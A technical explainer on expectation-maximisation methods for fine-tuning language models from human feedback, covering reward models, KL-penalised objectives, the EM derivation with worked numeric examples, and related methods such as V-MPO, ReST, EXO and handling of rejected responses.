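# Expectation-maximisation methods for training language models from human feedback

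## Background: human feedback, language models and the EM algorithm

Expectation-maximisation (EM) methods train a language model on people's judgements of its responses. They treat "this response is a good one" as an event and adjust the model to make that event more probable. Training alternates between two steps. The first step estimates which responses a better version of the model would give. The second trains the model to give those responses, using supervised learning that gives some responses more weight than others. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named the underlying algorithm in 1977 and presented it as a general way to fit statistical models when part of the data is missing.

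A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then learns from example answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Good example answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness nobody can write the one correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as a main reason for the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). EM methods are one way to carry out this stage. Most published tests of these methods use small and mid-sized models, and score the results with other models rather than with people.

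### The probability of a whole response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a model may handle "learning", in an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, as "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt and whatever it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

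$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, and $y_{<j}$ is the tokens before the $j$-th. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Long responses have very small probabilities, so in practice people use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Supervised fine-tuning raises $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for the responses in a dataset.

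A language model can be seen as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a *policy*, and from here on "the policy" means the language model being trained.

Finding the probability of one response takes little compute, but summing any quantity over all possible responses is infeasible. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{51}$ sequences of just ten tokens. EM methods involve such a sum almost from the start.

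### Feedback as data

Human feedback is most often a choice between two responses. In PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on responses from several models, one person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The training record contains the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

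Labellers often give more than a binary choice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. Developers still commonly reduce these ratings to a binary choice before training. Lambert also warns against reading too much into the word "preferred", because the preferred response was only judged better than the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong.

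The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) lists accept-or-reject labels alongside pairwise choices. Each accept-or-reject label applies to a single response, so a chat application can collect them during everyday use through a thumbs-up button, without needing a second response to the same prompt. However, a thumbs-up does not show whether another response would have been better.

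Written comments are the least used form of feedback, although they contain the most information. An interface from Anthropic's early RLHF work let labellers add notes to a conversation alongside their choice. Lambert lists learning from natural-language feedback among the approaches that researchers have explored in less detail, since this richer signal is more complicated to collect.

Collecting human feedback at scale can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Many teams therefore use labels from another AI model or a ready-made scoring model, so the "human feedback" in an experiment may come from people only indirectly.

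### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison tells a developer which of two responses won, whereas most training methods need a number for each response on its own. A *reward model* supplies it. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its output layer and putting in its place a layer that produces a single score, $r(x, y)$. To fit the scores to the comparisons they need an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

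$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_w$ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the dataset.

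The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the predicted choices. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that all annotators choose by the same rule, but they do not. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each annotator. An annotator with a reliability of zero chooses at random, and one with a higher reliability follows the scores more closely. However, this number does not distinguish careless annotators from those with different values.

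### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

Developers rarely train a policy solely to maximise its average score from the reward model. They usually also hold it near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this constraint: the reward model is reliable only on responses like the ones it learned from, and the policy's responses need to stay varied, since it could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

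The starting point is the *reference policy*, typically a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The usual measure of distance from it is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and $p$ gives them 0.5 and 0.5 while $q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ about 0.37. The standard objective puts the policy first:

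$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy, and both terms are averaged over prompts. The *temperature* $\tau$, which many papers write as $\beta$, controls how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference. Developers often apply the penalty to each response by subtracting $\tau(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from its reward. If a response is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.3 points.

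When the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the penalty is large if the policy often gives responses that the reference almost never gives. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a KL divergence, but with the data distribution first, so the penalty is large if the policy gives very low probability to responses in the data. The M-step of EM methods uses this order too. Authors use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide.

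Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as attention has moved to reasoning tasks, where many training setups omit it.

### Policy gradient

The first term of the objective is hard to maximise directly because text is made of discrete tokens, so a sampled response does not change smoothly with the model's parameters. The standard solution is the *policy gradient*. The current policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable, in proportion to their scores. The cycle then repeats with new samples from the updated policy.

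Most versions first subtract a baseline such as the average score. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5, so the update pushes the probability of the first up, leaves the second alone and pushes the other two down. A baseline that does not depend on the response being scored makes individual updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. Noise is the method's main weakness because each update relies on a handful of samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers compare with EM methods, refine this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

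An individual policy-gradient update is much like a supervised fine-tuning update, since both change $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for particular responses. In policy gradient, though, the responses must come from the current policy or a policy close to it, and their weights can be negative.

### The EM algorithm, with two coins

*What is the expectation maximization algorithm?* (Do and Batzoglou, 2008) explains EM with two coins, A and B, of unknown bias. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it ten times, then repeats this four more times. The five sets of tosses contain 5, 9, 8, 4 and 7 heads.

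If we know which coin produced each set, we can estimate each coin's chance of heads by counting. Coin A produced the sets with 9, 8 and 7 heads, a total of 24 heads in 30 tosses, so its estimated chance of heads is 0.80. Coin B produced 9 heads in 20 tosses, which gives 0.45.

Now suppose that nobody wrote down the coins. To estimate the biases one would need to know which coin made which set, and to work out which coin made which set one would need the biases. EM breaks the circle by starting from a guess, say 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, and alternating:

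- The *E-step* (for expectation) computes, under the current guess, how probable it is that each set came from coin A. For the set with 9 heads the answer is 0.80, and for the set with 4 heads it is 0.35.
- The *M-step* (for maximisation) re-estimates the biases by counting, with each set divided between the coins in those proportions. The 9-head set adds about 7.2 heads to A's count and 1.8 to B's. In total A receives 21.3 heads and 8.6 tails, and its new estimate is 0.71. B's is 0.58.

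After ten rounds, the estimates are 0.80 for A and 0.52 for B. A's matches the estimate from the full record, but B's is too high, mostly because the set with 7 heads is ambiguous. EM ends up assigning about 60% of that set to A, which produced all of it, and the rest to B. EM finds the biases that best explain the visible tosses, which may differ from the true ones.

The reason that the alternation works is a lower bound. Write $d$ for the observed data, $z$ for the hidden variable and $\theta$ for the parameters. The aim is to maximise the log-likelihood, $\log p(d; \theta) = \log \sum_z p(d, z; \theta)$, in which the sum inside the logarithm makes direct solution hard. For any distribution $q(z)$ over the hidden variable,

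$$\log p(d; \theta) \;\ge\; \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p(d, z; \theta)}{q(z)}$$

The gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid d; \theta))$. The E-step sets $q$ to the probabilities of the hidden variable given the data and the current parameters, which makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and changes $\theta$ to raise the bound. Since the log-likelihood never lies below the bound, it must rise by at least as much. In the coin example, the log-likelihood rises from about −33.1 at the first guess to −31.9 after one round and −31.6 after ten.

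The log-likelihood does not fall even if the M-step only increases the bound rather than maximising it. This is convenient when the parameters are the weights of a language model and each M-step is a limited amount of training. But EM can still settle on a poor solution, depending on where it starts. If the first guess gives both coins the same bias, the E-step splits every set of tosses evenly between the coins, and both estimates become 0.66 and stay there.

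### Where to put the hidden variable

The EM algorithm does not specify the hidden variable. In learning from feedback, several quantities could be treated as hidden, and each choice leads to a different training method.

| Hidden variable | What the E-step computes | What the M-step does |
|---|---|---|
| Which coin made each set of tosses | The probability that each set came from coin A | Re-estimates the biases from divided counts |
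| The response itself | How probable each response is, given that the response is a good one | Fine-tunes the policy on responses weighted by that probability |
| Whether a preference label is correct | The probability that each label is right | Trains on each comparison in proportion to that probability |
| Which type of annotator gave the label | The probability that each annotator belongs to each group | Trains a separate reward model or policy for each group |

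For example, if one label in five is wrong and the current reward model gives the response marked as preferred only a 30% chance of being the better one, the label has a 63% chance of being right. If the reward model instead gave that response a 90% chance, the label would have a 97% chance of being right. The M-step would give much more weight to the second comparison than to the first.

Treating the response as the hidden variable is the least intuitive choice, and it is why EM methods are known as an alternative to reinforcement learning. With coins and doubtful labels, somebody recorded the observed data. Here the "observation" is that the response succeeded, which nobody has seen happen. The method assumes success and infers which responses would account for it.

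## What the EM derivation proves

To put "this response is a good one" into mathematics, give every response a *success variable* $S$, which is 1 if the response is a good one and 0 if it is not. A policy's chance of success on a prompt is then a sum over all possible responses:

$$\log p_\pi(S=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, p(S=1 \mid x, y)$$

EM methods try to raise this number. Human feedback enters through the factor $p(S=1 \mid x, y)$, the *success likelihood*. With thumbs-up data, it can be 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. With a reward model, it is usually proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so strictly one should subtract the highest possible reward before exponentiating, but this only multiplies every response's likelihood by the same constant, which later cancels.

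The EM derivation does not determine the success likelihood. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) call it a design choice that depends on the information available.

### From success to weighted fine-tuning

The derivation uses the same lower bound as the coin example, with the response in the place of the unknown coin. For any distribution $q$ over responses,

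$$\log p_\pi(S=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, p(S=1 \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

This holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q$ to $p_\pi(y \mid S=1, x)$, the distribution of the policy's responses given that they succeeded.

The E-step closes the gap. It takes the reference policy as the current policy and sets $q$ equal to the distribution of its successful responses, which Bayes' rule supplies:

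$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(S=1 \mid x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(S=1 \mid x, y)$$

This is the *target distribution*. A response gets a high target probability if the reference policy produces it fairly often and it is likely to succeed. The *normaliser* $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one and is also the reference policy's overall chance of success on the prompt.

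The M-step holds $q^*$ fixed and trains the policy to raise the bound. Only one term of the bound involves the trained policy $\pi_\theta$, so the training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_y q^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{p(S=1 \mid x, y)}{Z(x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's responses with a weight on each, which statisticians call weighted maximum likelihood. In practice, the reference policy generates $M$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and response $j$ gets the weight $\exp(r_j/\tau) / \sum_k \exp(r_k/\tau)$. A sum over these samples replaces the infeasible sum over all responses.

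*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the same two steps and explains how they differ in practice from ordinary reinforcement learning. Policy gradient keeps drawing new responses from a policy that changes with every update, whereas an EM method draws a batch from a fixed policy and then trains on it for any number of updates. If the success likelihood is the reward, the first gradient update of an M-step is identical to a policy-gradient update, but the two methods diverge from the second update onwards.

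### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy has four possible responses to a prompt, all equally likely, with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, and that $\tau = 1$. The exponentiated rewards are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives target probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If the M-step matches the target exactly, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.49.

Repeating the step with the new policy as the reference multiplies each probability by the same factor as before and gives 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, with an average reward of 1.84. One step from the original reference with $\tau = 0.5$ would have given the same distribution, since multiplying by $\exp(r)$ twice is the same as multiplying by $\exp(r/0.5)$ once. After $k$ rounds, the effective temperature is $\tau/k$. A developer who refreshes the reference every round therefore lets the policy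 move steadily further from the original model, even though $\tau$ stays the same.

The weights also determine how much data each update effectively uses. A common measure is the *effective number of samples*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 4 if four responses have equal weights and 1 if a single response has all the weight. In the example, it is about 2.1 after one step. If the second step reuses the same four samples, it falls to about 1.3.

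A low effective number makes training unstable because the update depends on very few responses, so another draw of samples could lead to a quite different policy. It also makes the weights more sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the second response 2 instead of 1. The best response's weight then drops from 0.64 to 0.46 at $\tau = 1$, and from 0.86 to 0.49 at $\tau = 0.5$.

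Larger batches help little when $\tau$ is small compared with the spread of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the effective share of a large batch is $\exp(-s^2/\tau^2)$. This share is 37% when $\tau$ equals $s$ but only 1.8%, or about one response in 55, when $\tau$ is half of $s$. When $s$ is one point and $\tau = 0.1$, weighted fine-tuning becomes training on the highest-scoring sample, and no feasible batch is large enough to prevent this.

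Drawing new responses between steps partly helps. In the example, a second step on fresh samples from the updated policy has an effective share of 82%, compared with 33% for reweighting the original samples at $\tau = 0.5$. But about 64% of those fresh samples would be the same top response. The effective share measures only how evenly the weight is spread over the samples, so it can be high even when many of them are nearly identical.

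### The same target as reinforcement learning

The target distribution with exponentiated rewards is also the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective that developers use in RLHF. By the definition of $q^*$, the reward of a response equals $\tau\big(\log q^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big)$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \tau \log Z(x) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*)$$

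Here $Z(x)$ is the reference policy's average exponentiated reward, which does not depend on $\pi$. The left-hand side is therefore largest when $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*)$ is zero, that is, when $\pi = q^*$. So one exact EM step, with exponentiated rewards and a fixed reference policy, reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of the identity.

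In the example, the objective rises from 0.50 to its maximum of 1.05 after one step, then falls to 0.91 after the second. The second step raises the average reward by another 0.35, but it also more than doubles the KL divergence from the original reference policy, from 0.44 to 0.93. Whether the second step is a good idea depends on how much the developer trusts the reward model as the policy moves away from the original, which EM cannot determine.

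### From relative payoffs to V-MPO

The method began as a way to analyse an older learning rule, the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton described in 1989 and which does not follow a gradient. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped this procedure onto EM to prove that, under certain circumstances, it is certain to increase the mean return, even when it changes the parameters by large amounts. In terms of the derivation above, the success likelihood is the reward itself, and an action's new probability is its share of the total expected payoff. A policy gradient has no comparable guarantee for large changes, because a gradient only describes what happens close to the current parameters.

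A reward can serve as a success likelihood only if it is never negative. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) starts with unbounded rewards, so it transforms them with an exponential, $\tau \exp(-\tau r)$, in which $r$ behaves as a cost and $\tau$ multiplies it instead of dividing it. The algorithm learns $\tau$ along with the policy by setting it, after each round, to one over the weighted average cost, so the weighting grows sharper as performance improves. In a one-dimensional test, this made learning about four times as fast.

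Peters and Schaal wanted to control robot arms and tested the method on simulated ones. Their policy was a Gaussian whose mean was a linear function, so the M-step was a weighted least-squares regression with an exact solution. The M-step for a language model has no such solution, so gradient training can only approach the target.

Relative entropy policy search, which Jan Peters, Katharina Mülling and Yasemin Altün published in 2010, changed how the temperature is set. The user chooses a limit on the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, and the temperature follows from that limit. In the four-response example, a limit of 0.44 would give $\tau = 1$, and 0.93 would give $\tau = 0.5$. The limit is easier to choose than a temperature because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

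*Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation* (MPO), from a 2018 DeepMind paper, weights each action by its exponentiated value, where value is the total future reward expected after taking the action. It also adds a second KL term to the M-step to keep the new policy near the old one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, several of whom worked on MPO, say this term was there to stop the policy from losing its randomness too quickly. The term acts as a prior over policies, which explains the "a posteriori" in the name.

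MPO needs a learned estimate of the value of every action in every state. Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, replaced it with an estimate of the value of each state, which is easier to learn. One round of V-MPO runs as follows:

1. A fixed copy of the policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of data.
2. A value network estimates the return to be expected from each state. An action's *advantage* is the return actually observed after it minus that estimate.
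3. The algorithm discards the half of the batch with the lowest advantages and weights the rest by $\exp(A/\eta)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is a temperature that training adjusts to respect a KL limit.
4. The policy trains on the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, under a separate limit on its KL divergence from the old policy.

Discarding the lower half improved learning substantially. On two suites of video-game-like tasks, Atari-57 and DMLab-30, a single V-MPO agent trained on all the tasks in a suite beat previously reported scores. Song and colleagues did not need the entropy bonus that policy-gradient methods usually rely on to prevent collapse. They contrast this with earlier attempts to combine relative entropy policy search with neural networks, which performed very poorly and often got stuck in local optima. The comparison suggests that the EM weighting alone was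 not enough to make large networks train reliably, and that much of the reliability came from the extra limit in the M-step.

V-MPO seems to have had few users outside DeepMind at first. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, released what he believed to be the first public implementation to match the original results. Lehmann classes V-MPO as a policy-gradient algorithm, while Song and colleagues present it as an alternative to policy gradients. The two descriptions are compatible because Lehmann's definition includes any method that trains a policy by gradient ascent on some measure of performance.

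### How the success likelihood determines the method

Singh and colleagues point out that several well-known ways of fine-tuning language models are the same EM procedure with different success likelihoods. The table applies the main choices of likelihood to the four responses with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Success likelihood | Target probabilities | Effective number of samples | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
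| Exponentiated reward, $\tau = 1$ | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 2.1 | Reward-weighted regression, MPO |
| Exponentiated reward, top half only | 0.731, 0.269, 0, 0 | 1.6 | V-MPO |
| The reward itself, after adding 1 to each | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167, 0 | 2.6 | Relative payoff procedure |
| 1 if the reward exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.0 | Reinforced self-training (ReST) |
| 1 for the best of the group, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) |

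ReST runs several M-steps on one batch and raises the threshold each time. Singh and colleagues' variant, ReST^EM, uses right-or-wrong rewards, so every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same responses. It generates answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. Singh and colleagues tested it on mathematics and programming.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and these choices differ in how much they depend on it. With exponentiated rewards, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect because the constant cancels. If the success likelihood is the reward itself, the zero point strongly affects the targets. For example, adding 2 instead of 1 to each reward would give targets of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A fixed threshold also depends on the zero point. Exponentiated rewards are sensitive to scale instead, and doubling all the scores has the same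 effect as halving $\tau$. Only the best-of-group rule is unaffected by either change, but it discards all but one response.

All the rules in the table give little or no weight to bad responses, so the policy learns almost nothing about what to avoid. EM needs an extension before it can learn from rejected responses.

### What the guarantee covers

The case for EM as a stable method rests on the argument from the coin example, which here becomes a short chain of inequalities. Write $\mathcal{L}(\pi, q)$ for the lower bound. For one round that starts from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and ends at $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$,

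$$\log p_{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}(S=1) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}, q^*) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}, q^*) \;=\; \log p_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(S=1)$$

So the chance of success cannot fall. The equality on the right requires an exact E-step, and the inequality in the middle requires an M-step that does not lower the bound. With many prompts, the guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so the chance of success on a particular prompt can still fall.

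The derivation requires an exact E-step, but language model training approximates it with a few sampled responses per prompt. Any response outside the sample gets a weight of zero, however good it is. The weights for each prompt also sum to one, even when every sample is bad. If all four responses to a prompt are equally bad, each gets a weight of 0.25 and the policy trains on all of them.

The requirement on the M-step is easier to meet, at least when training continues from the current policy with a sensible learning rate. ReST^EM, however, restarts training from the original pretrained model at every M-step, because Singh and colleagues found that this preserves performance on other tasks. The inequality then holds only if the restarted model fits the target at least as well as the policy it replaces.

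If the definition of success changes between rounds, the guarantee also applies only within each round, not over the whole of training. V-MPO computes advantages relative to the latest policy and adjusts its temperature during training, so each round raises the probability of a slightly different event.

Even if all the conditions hold, the quantity that rises may not be the one that matters. With exponentiated rewards, that quantity is the logarithm of the average of $\exp(r/\tau)$, which favours gambles. When $\tau$ is large, $\tau$ times this logarithm is roughly the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\tau$. Suppose a model can answer a question with a hedge, which always scores 1, or with a guess, which scores 3 if right and −1 if wrong. Its guesses are right 30% of the time, and training can change only how often it guesses. A guess scores 0.2 on average, so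 the model should hedge. Starting from half hedges and half guesses with $\tau = 1$, an EM step raises the share of guesses to 70%. The average reward falls from 0.60 to 0.44, while the quantity in the guarantee rises from 1.50 to 1.65.

The average reward cannot fall if the policy can match the target exactly, because shifting probability towards higher-scoring responses always raises the average. It also cannot fall if the success likelihood is the reward, as in Dayan and Hinton, because the guarantee then applies directly to the average reward.

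A bigger gap is that the reward model defines success. Suppose it wrongly gives the worst of the four earlier responses a score of 4. The E-step then assigns that response a target probability of 0.83. The EM step still does what the theory requires, but the true average reward falls from 0.50 to −0.56. Exponentiation makes this kind of error especially harmful, because one response with a badly inflated score can outweigh all the others.

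### Two orders of the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and EM with exponentiated rewards have the same target distribution, $q^*$, but minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. The KL-penalised objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*)$, while the M-step minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, \pi)$. If the policy $\pi$ can represent $q^*$ exactly, both objectives have $q^*$ as their optimum, so the direction matters only when it cannot.

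Suppose a model that writes letters is too limited to match the closing to the opening, and the target distribution is split evenly between letters that are formal throughout and letters that are casual throughout. If the target comes first in the KL divergence, the best such model uses each opening and each closing half the time, so half of its letters mix the two styles, for example by beginning "Dear Sir" and ending "Cheers". If the policy comes first, mixed letters carry an infinite penalty because the target never contains them, so the model writes only formal letters or only casual ones. Weighted maximum likelihood therefore trains a model to cover every kind of good response, even if it also produces some bad ones, while policy-gradient objectives tend to train it to produce only some of the good responses.

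Ji and colleagues argue for putting the policy first, partly because the standard objective uses this order. They also cite a proof from computational complexity theory that models which generate text one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form of $q^*$. The policy will therefore always differ from $q^*$ somewhere, and they think it should do so by missing some good responses, since users only see what the policy generates.

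Their method, *efficient exact optimisation* (EXO), draws $K$ responses from the reference policy and computes two sets of weights over them. The target weights come from the exponentiated rewards, and the policy's weights come from the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two sets, with the policy's weights first. As $K$ grows without limit, the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL-penalised objective, whatever the form of the policy. Ji and colleagues also prove that a generalised form of DPO minimises the divergence with the target first. That result also requires $K$ to grow without limit, whereas ordinary DPO uses two responses. The M-step of EM minimises the target-first divergence by construction, so the criticism applies more directly to EM than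 to DPO. However, their comparison does not include weighted maximum likelihood.

The experiments favour EXO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, EXO's summaries beat the human-preferred ones in the dataset 64% of the time, compared with 41% for the generalised DPO, which learned from the same reward model. In a separate test with a smaller model, training the generalised DPO on eight responses per prompt instead of four worsened its trade-off between reward and KL divergence, as one would expect if covering more of the target makes the policy spread its probability too widely. However, PPO also uses the policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, and it won 52% of the time. The 12-point gap between PPO and EXO must therefore come from something other than the order of the arguments, and the same may be true of part of the gap between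 EXO and DPO.

There is also a reasonable case for putting the target first. The most practical reason is that weighted maximum likelihood can use a fixed batch of responses, with weights that do not depend on the changing policy. This order also protects variety, which matters if people want different things or if later rounds need a range of responses to choose from. Ji and colleagues accept this, but add that variety is worth having only if the extra responses are good, and that the policy-first objective retains some variety because it rewards randomness.

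The picture of a policy caught between two good answers may also exaggerate the problem. Ji and colleagues illustrate it with a single-peaked curve fitted to a target with several peaks. Unlike the letter-writer above, a real language model chooses each token based on all the previous ones, so a letter that opens formally usually stays formal. How much probability falls on bad responses depends on the particular model, and the complexity result does not determine it.

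*Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dia, 2026) restates the same connection from a reinforcement learning perspective. It builds a target $q^*$ from the old policy and exponentiated advantages, and shows that the basic PPO objective contains only the reward part of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*)$. PPO compensates for the missing part with early stopping and with clipping, which limits how much an update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability. Dia calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q^*)$ the "forward" divergence, while Ji and colleagues call it "reverse".

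Dia's remedy, which is not an M-step, treats the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model as a population of policies. Each policy moves towards high-reward responses, while a repulsive term keeps the population from converging on one behaviour. The method aims to keep the policy-first objective without the usual loss of variety. It also monitors the effective number of samples, computed from how far the current policy has moved from the one that generated the data, and collects new data when that number drops too low.

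Dia tested the method on only one model, which has 33 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active at a time. The method beat GRPO by 179 rating points on Codeforces, a programming competition site, when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, but there was no gain at 8,000. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the improvement was 2.6 percentage points at 8,000 tokens and 1.6 at 16,000. Dia did not report how the KL divergence or the effective number of samples changed during training, so we can't tell whether the gains came from better coverage of the target.

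## How EM can learn from rejected responses

When people only accept or reject responses, the success likelihood is 1 or 0, and the M-step becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses. The rejected ones get a weight of zero, which can waste most of the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sampled 32,000 answers to mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21,419 of them, about two-thirds, were wrong. A prompt with no accepted response contributes nothing, even though the policy most needs to improve on such prompts.

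In theory, accepted responses are enough to train on, because probabilities add to one and a policy that matches the target distribution gives every rejected response a probability of zero. In practice, there are only a few samples per prompt, so a response missing from the accepted ones may be bad or may not have been sampled. Rejected responses help because they are known to be bad.

### Why a negative weight alone fails

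The obvious fix is to give rejected responses a weight of −1. For one accepted response $y_a$ and one rejected response $y_r$, training would then minimise

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_a \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.25. The first term can fall by at most 1.39, when the accepted response reaches a probability of 1. But each tenfold cut in the rejected response's probability lowers the second term by 2.30, whether the cut is from 0.1 to 0.01 or from one in a billion to one in ten billion, so the loss has no lower bound. Before long, almost all further reduction in the loss comes from suppressing responses that the policy would practically never produce anyway.

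The rejected term also does not depend on where the lost probability goes. If a model learns not to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the term falls by the same amount whether the model switches to Canberra or to gibberish.

Zehua Liu and colleagues prove that the derivative of this loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Their conclusion that gradients explode is somewhat overstated, because a language model outputs *logits*, raw scores that are then converted into probabilities, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is never more than 1. The push on the logit therefore stays bounded, but it does not fade. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe logits heading towards minus infinity until the model degenerates. When they trained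 Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics with plain negative weights, accuracy deteriorated substantially as the policy moved away from the one that had generated the data.

Policy gradient methods routinely use negative weights. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that with right-or-wrong rewards and a share $p$ of correct responses, each wrong response gets a weight of $-p$. Negative weights cause less trouble when the samples come from the current policy, because a wrong response is rarely sampled once it has become unlikely. An EM method trains on a batch from a fixed policy, so a rejected response stays in the batch however unlikely it has become.

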